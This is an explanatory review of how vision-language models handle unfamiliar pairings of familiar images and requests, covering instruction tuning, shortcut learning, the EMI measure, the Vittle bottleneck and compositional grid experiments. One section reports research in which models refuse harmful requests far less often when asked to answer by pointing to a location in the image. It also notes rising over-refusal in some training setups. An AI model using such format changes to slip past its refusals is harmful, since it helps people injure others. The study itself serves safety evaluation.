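# How well multimodal models follow instructions when familiar images and requests are deliberately recombined

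## What it means to recombine an instruction and an image

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a photograph of a street and ask what is happening there. Much of its ability to follow instructions comes from instruction tuning, which trains it on examples that each contain a request, often an image, and the response the developer wants. No set of examples pairs every request with every image. People mostly want receipts read and streets described, so some pairings are very common and others very rare, even though each image and each request is ordinary. A recombination is a new pairing or arrangement of parts that are each familiar from training. Researchers build recombinations to distinguish a model that follows the instruction from one that has only learned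 which response usually goes with which image.

### How an image gets into a language model

The common design has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each patch of the image. A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors and the text of the request, and generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

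Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an early and influential model of this type, LLaVA, with a projector that was a single matrix W. For an image V and an encoder g, the language model receives

H = W · g(V)

where each vector in H has the same length as a word vector. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in the later Qwen 2.5 VL models: the patch vectors simply go into the language model's context like those of any other token.

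Newer models keep this design and add to it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that is a small two-layer network, which merges each 2×2 block of visual features into one token. Extra connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Training starts with the projector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, then continues with the encoder, projector and language model together for roughly a trillion more, with text-only material mixed in to protect the language model's existing abilities. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5's training natively interleaves text, images and video, so the idea of a finished language model with vision added afterwards fits older systems better than the newest ones.

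### What instruction tuning rewards

Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, write out the standard objective. For an image V, an instruction I and a desired response made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, training minimises

L = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | V, I, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to the example's actual next token. The sum includes only the response tokens. LLaVA's training applied this objective twice, first to 595,000 image-caption pairs while adjusting only W, then to 158,000 instruction examples while adjusting both W and the language model.

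Any cue that helps predict the next token lowers the loss, whether or not it has to do with the instruction. A cue that produces the right behaviour in training without the model following the instruction is a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues worry mainly about answers that a model can guess from the question alone. To measure how much the image contributes, they compared the log-probability of a response given the real image with its log-probability given random noise instead. When they also trained a small model to predict the instruction from the image, the image's contribution rose by a relative 9%, with no new training data. So the usual loss had left some of the information in the image unused, at least in that model.

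A model can also take the opposite shortcut, responding to the image while largely ignoring the request. The way Liu and colleagues made their data shows how this could arise. They gave a text-only GPT-4 the captions and object positions for one image at a time and had it write matching questions and answers. Every request was therefore written to fit its picture, so the data give little evidence about requests that nobody would think to make of that picture. Early models also picked up stylistic habits. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, and that a rival model, InstructBLIP, could give short answers even when the user had asked for detail.

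### Unfamiliar parts and unfamiliar pairings

A test is in distribution when its inputs and right answers have the same joint probabilities as the training data, and out of distribution otherwise. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses the term covariate shift for cases where the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. The term covers both a receipt in an alphabet the model has never seen and an everyday receipt paired with an odd request. The model lacks the knowledge to handle the first, but it has all the knowledge it needs for the second, provided that training taught it the parts separately.

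A small example makes the difference exact. Suppose the training data contain two sorts of photograph and two requests, in these proportions:

| | "Read out the text" | "Describe the scene" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a receipt | half of the examples | none |
| Photograph of a street | none | half of the examples |

The model is then tested on the two empty cells, in equal numbers. The marginal distributions, meaning how often each part occurs by itself, stay the same because each kind of photograph and each request still makes up half of the data. The joint distribution, meaning how often the parts occur together, changes completely. A model that ignores the request, transcribing every receipt and describing every street, does the right task on all of the training examples and none of the test examples.

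Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, supply formulas that put numbers on this. Let p and q be the probabilities in training and in testing, y the right task, and z a feature that does not determine y, here the sort of photograph. Diversity shift is half the total difference between p(z) and q(z), summed over the features that occur in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift looks at the features that occur in both:

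D = ½ Σ_z √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

Both quantities range from 0 to 1. In the example, receipts and streets each make up half of the photographs in both training and testing, so diversity shift is 0. Receipts are always paired with transcription in training and always with description in testing. Streets are paired the opposite way, so correlation shift is 1. If every test image were of a kind absent from training, such as an X-ray, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift would be 0.

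In real training data, unusual combinations of concepts are usually rare rather than absent. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that combinations of concepts are sparse even in large datasets. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) starts from the same problem, which is that training covers the common combinations, but users ask the same questions about rare ones.

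The difficulty of a recombination depends on how much of it training has covered. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets with labelled factors such as shape, size and colour. They varied how many factors each test image had to share with its nearest training example. No model generalised properly to factor values absent from training, while almost every model was perfect on combinations that training had covered. Accuracy on recombinations fell in between, and in most cases it rose with the number of shared factors. These classifiers do not follow instructions, so their accuracy figures do not transfer to vision-language models, but the ordering is a good reason to check how far the pairings in any recombination test are from the nearest ones in training.

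### What "adversarial" covers

The word is used for work with quite different aims. In its mildest use, it describes a fixed test built so that known shortcuts fail. *NaturalBench* (2024) is one such test, and it has the same shape as the table above. Each item combines two images with two questions, and the right answers alternate. The strictest score gives credit only when a model gets all four combinations right, so a model that repeats one answer whatever the image gets no credit. The design works. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on the questions and answers without any images did far better than chance on several older benchmarks, and sometimes as well as a model trained with the images, but it could not beat chance on NaturalBench.

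In a stronger sense of the word, researchers choose test items because a model fails on them. NaturalBench does some of this, since its image pairs are ones that two earlier models, CLIP and BLIP-2, had matched to the wrong captions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, trailed human accuracy by 50 to 70 points. Such numbers need careful interpretation. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains that if a model makes any errors, someone can gather them into a test on which it scores zero, and similar models will also do badly, whatever their general ability. A low score therefore shows that failures exist, but not that they are common. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering by failure can also distort model rankings, most of all when a strong model does the filtering. *What Will it Take to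 Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove coverage of skills the filtering model has already mastered. These problems affect NaturalBench less than most such tests, because the models used to filter it are not the ones it was built to evaluate.

An attacker is a person or program that studies how a model responds and adjusts the input until the attack works. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge of the system. A claim of robustness is hard to interpret without those details. A fixed test cannot show how well a model resists an attacker who adapts, so *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports separate results for fixed attacks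 and for attackers that optimise against its defence.

### The user's request and the standing rules

A deployed model has to follow both the user's request and the developer's standing rules for every conversation, such as refusing to help injure someone. Training examples teach both, but the two can conflict. When a request is harmful, the model has to understand what the user wants and then not do it. A model that gets better at handling unusual pairings of image and request will also get better at carrying out harmful ones, unless its refusals extend to them. The problem is greatest for compositional harm, where an image and a request are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

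Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, show that models can follow a harmful request in a new form but often fail to apply the rule for refusing it. They kept the image and the harmful question fixed and changed only the form of the output, asking for either a written answer or a location in the image, marked by a point or a box. All five models they tested refused less often when asked for a location. On average, the refusal rate fell from 62.9% to 19.4% for direct harm, from 75.9% to 16.7% for social stereotypes, and from 43.8% to 12.7% for physical safety.

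A follow-up experiment on one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, links this to the training examples. Training on safety examples only in question-and-answer form lowered its refusal of harmful location requests, from 9.7% to 1.8% on direct harm. Training on examples only in location form raised that rate to 94.2% and also increased refusal in words. However, it raised over-refusal, the share of harmless requests the model declined, from 15.3% to 55.0% on a separate benchmark.

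A standing rule alone can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three models on ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain whenever the answer was uncertain or not visible. With the instruction, all three declined questions they had answered without it. Corrupting the image still changed the score of the first word of these refusals, so the image was affecting the output. This rule targets guessing rather than harm, but the result shows that a model can take in the image without doing what the user asked. Tuning a model on one kind of instruction can also make it worse at following the other. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) recounts earlier findings that further tuning on entirely benign instructions made text-only models less safe.

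### Output instructions after visual tuning

Learning to use images can make a language model worse at following even simple instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (December 2025), Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues measured this for instructions about the format of the answer. They used the LLaVA-1.5 design with either Llama 2-Chat 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the language model, and tuned versions on different datasets. One was the standard LLaVA set of about 150,000 examples, which contains no explicit format instructions. The others were sets of 5,000 examples that the team generated, with or without images and with or without a format instruction in the request.

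The test used only text. It gave the model nine two-way classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and specified which label to output for each class. The labels were natural ("positive" for a positive review), neutral ("foo") or reversed ("negative" for a positive review). Reversed labels are themselves a small recombination, since they pair familiar words with familiar classes in an unfamiliar way. Scoring used F1, which combines the share of the model's words that belong to the right label with the share of the label that the model produced. If the right output is "positive", the answer "the movie review is positive" scores 0.4 rather than 1.

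Among the versions built on Llama 2-Chat, tuning lowered F1 under all three labelling schemes, except in the version tuned on text with format instructions. The standard LLaVA data caused a marked drop. Text-only tuning without format instructions also lowered F1, so images were not the main cause. Versions tuned with format instructions scored higher than matching versions tuned without them, whether or not the training data included images.

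To fix the problem, Shiono and colleagues mixed their 5,000 image examples with format instructions into the standard LLaVA set, where they made up only about 3% of the total. F1 rose for both language models. Recall, which only checks whether the right label appears somewhere in the answer, rose from 49.9% to 59.8% with Llama 2-Chat but barely changed with Llama 3.1, from 66.9% to 67.4%. So the fix mostly changed the form of Llama 3.1's answers, since it had already been giving the right label about as often, but inside an unwanted sentence. General visual skill held up on a small benchmark of 60 questions, where the score fell by one point with Llama 2-Chat and rose by 3.6 with Llama 3.1.

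These are small models with an older design, and agreement with a label is a narrow part of instruction-following, as the team acknowledges. The decline is not inevitable. In the Qwen3-VL report, the flagship model, whose training mix includes text-only data, beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. The test prompts also contained no images, so they cannot show whether a model's answers still track the question when the image changes too. A different measure, effective mutual information, is used for that.

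## Measuring how closely answers follow the question when inputs shift

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes effective mutual information (EMI), a measure of how strongly a model's answers depend on its inputs. The paper also derives upper bounds on how far EMI can fall between the training data and a test set. One of these bounds covers recombination, because it includes changes in which requests go with which images. The experiments tested blurred images, typing errors, translated questions and new photographs, but not recombination.

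### From mutual information to EMI

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which is 0 when only one outcome is possible and ln n when n outcomes are equally likely. The unit is the nat. For an input X, meaning an image and a request together, and a response Y,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The first term is the variety of responses across all inputs, and the second is the variety that remains for any given input. Mutual information is 0 if a model gives every input the same answer or answers at random, and high if it gives each input its own predictable answer. Lowering the instruction-tuning loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between inputs and desired responses.

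Raw mutual information is a poor way to compare a model's performance in different domains. Oh and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 2.0 on general questions and 1.0 on medical ones. The model may look half as good at medicine, but medical answers may also use a narrower range of words, in which case even perfect answers would score lower. EMI therefore subtracts the score of the right answers:

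EMI = I(X; model's response) − I(X; right response)

Suppose the right answers score 2.2 on the general questions and 1.0 on the medical ones. EMI is then −0.2 for general questions and 0 for medical ones, so by this measure the model does slightly better on medicine. The EMI difference is EMI on familiar data minus EMI on shifted data. A positive difference means that, relative to the right answers, the model's answers depend less on the input after the shift.

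The team offers EMI as a cheap substitute for win rate, which is the share of test items on which a judge scores the model's response above a reference response. The judge is usually another language model. A theorem connects EMI to a smoother version of win rate, for a judge that scores each response by its log-probability among right responses. If the model's responses are on average within δ of the right distribution (in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), the two quantities differ by at most

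δ + 4.4 · δ^(1/8)

This guarantee is weak. Even for a very accurate model with δ = 0.01, it allows a gap of about 2.5 nats, which is more than either score in the medical example. It is also not useful for a model that is confidently wrong, which is the kind of failure a test on shifted data should catch. The case for EMI as a stand-in for win rate therefore depends on the measured correlations.

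### The two bounds

Both bounds use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, D, which measures how far each of two distributions is from their average. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for distributions that do not overlap. With V for the image and T for the text of the request, the simple bound is

EMI difference ≤ Ĥ · [√D(V) + √D(T)] + 8 · Δ^(1/4)

- D(V) compares the training images with the test images, ignoring the requests.
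- D(T) compares the requests, ignoring the images.
- Ĥ, the entropy factor, adds the entropy of the right responses to an input and the entropy of the model's responses to it, and takes the largest such sum over all inputs.
- Δ compares the model's overall mix of responses with the right overall mix. It adds the divergence on the training data to the divergence on the test data.

This bound assumes that each request still comes with the same mix of images, that each image still comes with the same mix of requests, and that the right response to each input stays the same. Recombination breaks the first two assumptions by design. Together, those two also fix how common each image is relative to each request it appears with, so if chains of shared images and requests connect all of the data, the distribution of inputs cannot change. It can change only if the data fall into separate blocks, such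 as street photographs with questions about streets and medical scans with questions about medicine, and then only the relative sizes of the blocks can change.

The general bound drops these assumptions and adds three terms to the right-hand side:

Ĥ · [√D̄(T|V) + √D̄(V|T)] + 4 · E[D(Y|V,T)^(1/4)]

D̄(T|V) measures how much the requests that accompany a given image diverge between training and testing. It is the sum of two averages of this divergence, one over the training images and one over the test images. D̄(V|T) does the same for the images that accompany a given request. The last term measures how much the right responses to the same input differ between training and testing, averaged over the training inputs. It is 0 when the right responses do not change.

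Neither bound always holds for free-form text, because of a flaw in the Δ term. The term relies on a lemma that limits the difference between two distributions' entropies to 4 · D^(1/4), which is never more than about 3.7 nats. The real difference can be larger when there are many possible responses. For example, a model could be perfect on its training data but give one fixed answer to 10,000 test questions, each with a different right answer. Its EMI difference would be ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, but the formula would give at most 7.3 nats, since every response is certain and the entropy factor is therefore 0.

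### A recombination worked through

In a less extreme version of the receipt and street example, the two usual pairings (transcribing a receipt and describing a street) each have a probability of 0.45 in training, and the two unusual pairings each have 0.05. The test set swaps these probabilities. As before, the marginal distributions stay the same, so D(V) and D(T) are both 0, and checking the images and requests separately would reveal no shift.

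For a receipt, the probabilities of the two requests go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9. The average of the two distributions is 0.5 and 0.5, so the divergence is

D = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

Streets give the same figure. Adding the training average to the test average gives D̄(T|V) ≈ 0.74 nats, and by symmetry D̄(V|T) is also about 0.74. The dependence terms then total

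Ĥ · (√0.74 + √0.74) ≈ 1.72 · Ĥ

To get a figure in nats, suppose each task has two equally good responses that appear equally often among the right answers. The table compares three models that also give both responses equally often.

| Model | Right in training | Right in testing | EMI difference | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the request | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2.38 |
| Guesses which task to do when the pairing is unusual | 95% | 55% | 0.55 | 3.57 |
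| Answers from the image alone | 90% | 10% | 0 | 2.38 |

The bound is the same for the best model and the worst one. It limits how far EMI can fall but does not show that EMI falls at all, and EMI does not fall for the model that always follows the request. A large bound is a reason to run a test but cannot replace its result.

The more serious problem is that the EMI difference can miss the worst failure, in which a model confidently follows a shortcut, such as answering from the image alone and ignoring the request. These answers are as predictable from the input as correct ones, and mutual information measures how much answers depend on the input, not whether they depend on it in the right way. EMI can still detect answers that become vague or random under recombination.

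Splitting the measure would help here. Oh and colleagues point out that mutual information separates into a part for the image and a part for what the request adds once the image is fixed. In the example, the request adds about 0.33 nats to the right answers and nothing to the answers of the model that uses only the image. This gap is visible even in the training data. But their experiments use only the total.

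### Tests on 61 shifts

Oh and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The familiar data were LLaVA-Bench COCO, a set of 90 questions about everyday photographs. They made 34 synthetic shifts of this set by damaging the images (blur or frost at three strengths), the text (typing errors or replaced words at two strengths), or both. The 27 natural shifts combined photographs from a more varied collection, sorted into three levels of difficulty, with translations into German, Chinese, Korean, Greek, Arabic and Hindi.

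GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the responses, using text descriptions of the images. Win rates fell as the shifts became more severe, and fell most when both the image and the text changed. To estimate EMI, the team converted images, requests and responses into vectors with existing encoders, averaged the image and request vectors, and trained a small network to estimate the mutual information.

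EMI and win rate ranked the shifts in broadly similar orders. Depending on the model, their rank correlation was 0.65 to 0.79 for the synthetic shifts and 0.46 to 0.72 for the natural ones. The correlation also depended on how EMI was estimated. Across twelve ways of estimating it on the natural shifts, the correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.91, and 5 of the 48 results were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Once the small network was trained, estimating EMI was 138 times faster than having GPT-4o judge the answers.

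The EMI difference also rose with the simple bound. Across all four models, the correlation was 0.75 for synthetic shifts and 0.57 for natural ones, so the bound accounts for roughly a third of the variation in the natural case. A version of the bound without the Δ term, which can be computed without correct answers, still had a moderate correlation. These results support using the formula as a rough gauge of how severe a shift is. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the shifts do not meet its assumptions. For example, blurring every photograph while keeping the questions changes which images go with each question.

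The team did not test the general bound. They write that it may cover shifts driven by spurious correlation, which would include the receipts and streets, but they leave those shifts to future work. The models are also old, and the correlations might depend on the model even though the theory does not.

### Training a model to discard detail

A follow-up from the same group, Oh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*, tries to make models less sensitive to shifts. The idea is to have the model's internal vectors, Z, keep what they need for the response and drop other details of the input. As an objective, this means maximising

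I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

where β sets how heavily training penalises detail. Computing these quantities exactly is impractical, so the method, called Vittle, optimises an approximation:

1. The language model processes the image and the request as usual through the first 24 of its 32 layers.
2. For each token, a small added network outputs the mean and variance of a bell-shaped distribution, and the method draws a random vector from it.
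3. The method averages this vector with the token's original one and passes the result to the remaining layers.
4. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss for each distribution's distance from a common reference distribution. Keeping details of a particular input moves a token away from the reference, so it has a cost.

The reference distribution is either fixed in advance or learned during training. The mixture has to include the original vector, because training failed to converge when the random vector made up three quarters or more of the mixture. The added network increases the number of parameters by up to 1.5% and training time by about a fifth, but barely affects the speed of the finished model.

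The evaluation covered 45 datasets: 31 with open-ended questions, 10 that ask whether an object is in the picture, and 4 with fixed answer choices. They included 27 versions of LLaVA-Bench COCO with damaged images, damaged text or both, and three collections of unusual questions from real users. The table shows the score GPT-4o gave the model's answer as a percentage of the score it gave the reference answer. The Vittle results in the table use the fixed reference distribution.

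| Model | Training | Undamaged | Damaged image | Damaged text | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Standard | 77.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| | Vittle | 76.1 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Standard | 76.9 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 64.6 |
| | Vittle | 76.8 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| Prism-7B | Standard | 79.4 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| | Vittle | 79.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 63.2 |

Most of the gains were small, though Prism-7B's score rose by 9.4 points when both inputs were damaged. Each model did slightly worse on undamaged inputs. On questions about whether an object is present, LLaVA-1.5 7B improved by just under one point, with or without image damage. Learning the reference distribution worked better on the unusual user questions, raising one score from 156.9 to 168.8 and another from 51.6 to 54.6. Average accuracy on the fixed-choice tests barely changed.

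The group also compared Vittle with the method of Zhou and colleagues described earlier, which does the opposite by training the model to draw more information from the image. When both inputs were damaged, that method scored 58.9 and standard training scored 62.3. Drawing more information from the image is therefore not always better when the image is noisy.

Vittle also lowered the average EMI difference, from 0.026 to 0.025 with the fixed reference distribution and to 0.021 with the learned one. By the judge's scores, however, the fixed version was more robust. Its average score fell by 5.2 points when inputs were damaged, compared with 6.8 for the learned version and 8.5 for standard training. At least for differences this small, EMI is not a reliable way to tell which model is more robust.

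None of these shifts is a recombination in the sense used here. The damaged versions keep each question with its own picture, and the user questions are unusual in content as well as in how they are paired with pictures. The bound in this paper keeps the entropy differences instead of the Δ term, which avoids the flaw described above, but it still assumes that the dependence between image and text stays the same.

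Whether discarding detail would help with recombination depends on which details the model discards. Vittle places the image before the request, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the bottleneck compresses the image tokens without access to the request. A detail that only an unusual request needs could be among the first it discards. This risk is limited because half of each original vector gets through and the request's tokens have already drawn on the image for 24 layers.

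A robot experiment shows this risk in a related method. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, built a small model that turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. The model compresses each camera view to 48 tokens, and the instruction helps select what it keeps. On ten simulated tasks in which the scene does not reveal the goal, the model succeeded 95.8% of the time with the instruction and 9.2% without it. Adding a bottleneck penalty of the same general kind as Vittle's cut success to 33.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty suppressing instruction-dependent selection.

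Compression alone did not cause the drop, since the 48-token limit without the penalty gave 97.0% success across all 40 tasks in the benchmark, compared with 83.2% when the model received every image token. The experiment used one training seed and a model much smaller than LLaVA, so the size of the drop may not carry over to Vittle. The experiment does show that a bottleneck can remove the information a model needs to tell one instruction from another.

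### Other measures and newer models

No published work appears to test EMI or Vittle on newer models. Related work suggests that the accuracy losses measured on LLaVA may not be typical. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (2026) changed the language of the context and the query in a task where a model must track which items belong together. Accuracy fell towards 90% for a LLaVA model but stayed near 100% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in most conditions. A finer-grained score still showed some fragility in the Qwen model, whose accuracy fell most when the context was in Arabic.

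Other researchers have developed information-theoretic bounds for different questions. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) notes that a model's internal vectors can contain information that its language model cannot use. Ordinary mutual information between those vectors and the answer measures what an ideal decoder could extract, so the paper bounds what the actual decoder can extract. When the mismatch between the vectors and the decoder is large, the bound is far too loose to predict the size of the loss, but it still correctly ranks models and input types by how badly they are affected. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) applies a similar approach to vision-language-action models, vision-language models trained further to output robot movements. It proves an upper limit on capability and robustness combined, measuring both as mutual information between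 actions.

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) provides the measure that best addresses EMI's limitation. It splits the information behind a model's answer into four parts: what only the image provides, what only the text provides, what either could provide, and what emerges only from the combination. In the receipts example, this would distinguish the model that follows the request from the one that answers from the image alone. It would not show which of them is right, because the method does not use the correct answers.

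Xiu and colleagues applied it to 26 models, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma-3, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The part that only the image provides was consistently small. The models relied heavily on the combination of image and text in a general reasoning test and an object-presence test. In a medical test and another visual perception test, they relied less on the combination and more on the text. These benchmarks do not recombine images and requests, so the results describe how models use familiar kinds of input.

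They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 and measured it at eight points during training. The information that comes from combining image and text developed mainly during visual instruction tuning, rather than in the earlier stage that only aligns image vectors with the language model. The choice of instruction examples may therefore help explain why models fail under recombination.

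## Training on some combinations and testing on the rest

Developers rarely know exactly which combinations a web-scale training set contains, so it is hard to trace a large model's failures to its training examples. For *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh instead trained small image classifiers from scratch on data they fully controlled. They found that the variety of combinations in training matters much more than the number of images. They also found a geometric pattern inside the models that succeed, and proved two theorems about it.

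### The grid

Each experiment uses two concepts, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each. That makes n² combinations. In training, each value appears with only k values of the other concept, and the test uses the remaining combinations. With n = 4 and k = 2, the grid looks like this:

| | Ball | Cube | Cone | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | test | test |
| Blue | test | train | train | test |
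| Green | test | test | train | train |
| Yellow | train | test | test | train |

Training covers n·k combinations and leaves n·(n − k) for the test. Every colour and every shape appears equally often in training, so an unfamiliar colour or shape cannot explain a wrong answer. The receipt and street example is the same grid with n = 2 and k = 1.

The team used five main datasets: hearts of different sizes and orientations (dSprites), rendered 3D objects (Shapes3D), rendered animals against different backgrounds (PUG), coloured handwritten digits (Colored-MNIST), and irregular outlines that the team created (FSprites). It repeated the main tests on MPI3D, which contains photographs of real objects. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a separate linear output for each concept.

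The reported accuracies are optimistic because several choices favoured the models. The team saved a version of the model after each pass through the training data and kept the one that scored best on the test combinations, which nobody could do in practice. Stopping training at the wrong time therefore cannot explain the failures. The model also chose from a fixed list of labels and learned both concepts together, which let it reuse features.

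Real data leave large parts of the grid empty. The team checked which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairs never do. This probably overstates the problem, because the examples include words such as "electric" and "cheese", which few users will combine, and because a caption can leave out a property that the image shows. But plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are also rare or missing.

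### What more images, values and combinations did

With n = 3 and k = 2, the models were almost perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. Accuracy on digits fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. This could be because the models used colour to narrow down the digit. Each colour appeared with two of the three digits in training and with the third in the test, so this shortcut would rule out the right answer. Accuracy fell much less on other concepts, by 3% for orientation in FSprites and 17% for object colour in Shapes3D.

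Adding more training images barely helped. The team increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images for two datasets, and up to 120,000 for two others, but accuracy on new combinations stayed 60–80% below accuracy on familiar ones. This is less surprising because these runs used k = 1. If every red digit is a 3 and every 3 is red, a model can't learn from any number of such images whether a label refers to the color or the digit. The MPI3D photographs provide stronger evidence, because more images did not help there with k = 2 either.

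Accuracy rose with the number of values per concept (n) when the total number of images was held constant. In the main comparison, k was always n − 1, so the share of combinations in training also rose, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten. But accuracy also rose with n when k was fixed, even though the share of combinations in training then falls as n grows.

Training on **more combinations** helped models with new ones. On coloured digits with n = 10 and 60,000 images, accuracy on new combinations rose from 66.0% with k = 4 to 95.1% with k = 8. The irregular outlines were harder, and the ResNet-50 still got about one in five new combinations wrong after training on 13 of 14 per value. A vision transformer, the type of encoder that most vision-language models use, did worse than the ResNet-50 on the outlines (66.0% against 80.1%) but better on the coloured digits with k = 4 (71.0%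 against 66.0%).

### Adding and subtracting concepts

To find out why coverage matters, the team looked at the vectors that the network computes just before it chooses labels. These vectors are linearly factored if each one is a sum with one part per concept:

vector(red cube) = u(red) + u(cube)

If this holds, the vector for a combination the model has never seen follows from three that it has:

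red cube = red ball + blue cube − blue ball

The two "blue" parts cancel, as do the two "ball" parts, leaving "red" and "cube". Suppose each vector has two numbers, with blue ball at (1, 1), red ball at (2, 1) and blue cube at (2, 2). Red cube must then be at (2 + 2 − 1, 1 + 2 − 1) = (3, 2). Going from blue to red adds (1, 0) for both shapes, so what a classifier learns about colour from balls can carry over to cubes.

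The team used three measures to test how close real networks come to this. R² is the share of the variation in the vectors that such sums explain, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. Cosine similarity measures whether two concepts have separate directions, with 0 meaning perpendicular. Decodability measures whether the vectors contain the information at all. It is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the vectors with examples of every combination, including the ones held out from the original training.

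As training covered more of the grid, the networks went through three phases:

| Combinations in training | Decodability | Accuracy on new combinations | Structure of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Chance | Concepts tangled together |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% | Linear structure starts to appear |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, cosine similarity below 0.2 |

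These phases correspond to how many of the combinations are included in training, not to stages in the training of one network. In the middle phase, the vectors contain enough information to name both concepts, but a classifier trained on only some combinations does not reliably use that information on the others.

### Why two combinations can be enough

The 2025 theorem says that if the vectors are exactly linearly factored, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that gets every unseen combination right. The proof works as follows:

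1. Average the vectors of all the training images for each combination. If features such as position vary equally in every combination, they average out and leave a colour part plus a shape part.
2. Each average gives an equation, so there are 2n equations for the 2n unknown parts.
3. Solve the equations, then add the right parts to get the vector for any unseen combination.
4. Build a classifier for each concept that ignores the other one. This requires that no difference between colours can be imitated by differences between shapes. The theorem ensures this by assuming that the parts together span 2n − 1 dimensions.

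The proof treats the 2n equations as independent, but only 2n − 1 of them are, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape leaves all the sums unchanged. The conclusion still holds because classifying a new combination requires only the sums.

The layout of the training combinations also matters. The proof uses the diagonal pattern in the table above, which links every value to every other through a chain of shared colours and shapes. If red and blue appeared only as balls and cubes, and green and yellow only as cones and rings, each value would still appear in two combinations. But no shared colour or shape would connect the two groups, so the equations could not determine where a red cone should be.

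The theorem assumes vectors that are already linearly factored, and the networks in the experiments came close to that only after training on more than three quarters of the grid. The theorem therefore does not imply that training a network on two combinations per value will work.

### What pretrained encoders have learned

Large pretrained encoders might already have the right structure, so the team tested CLIP and DINO. CLIP is a dual encoder, a model that turns an image and a caption into separate vectors and scores the match by their similarity. DINO is a family of image encoders trained without captions or labels. The team recovered the colour and shape parts from two combinations per value, as in the proof. On every dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on unseen combinations for at least one concept, but no encoder was perfect on both concepts. CLIP did best on colour, and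 the second version of DINO did best on shape.

The second test trained a small non-linear classifier on each encoder's vectors and gave it more and more of the grid. The results for the irregular outlines were:

| Encoder | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
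| DINO ViT-L | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

Across the datasets, pretrained encoders beat the network trained from scratch, but they still needed a wide range of combinations in the training data. On images that contain a single object, a classifier using CLIP's vectors and trained on a quarter of the combinations got about a third of the new ones wrong. This matters for vision-language models because many of them, including LLaVA, use a CLIP image encoder.

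### Why the directions have to be perpendicular

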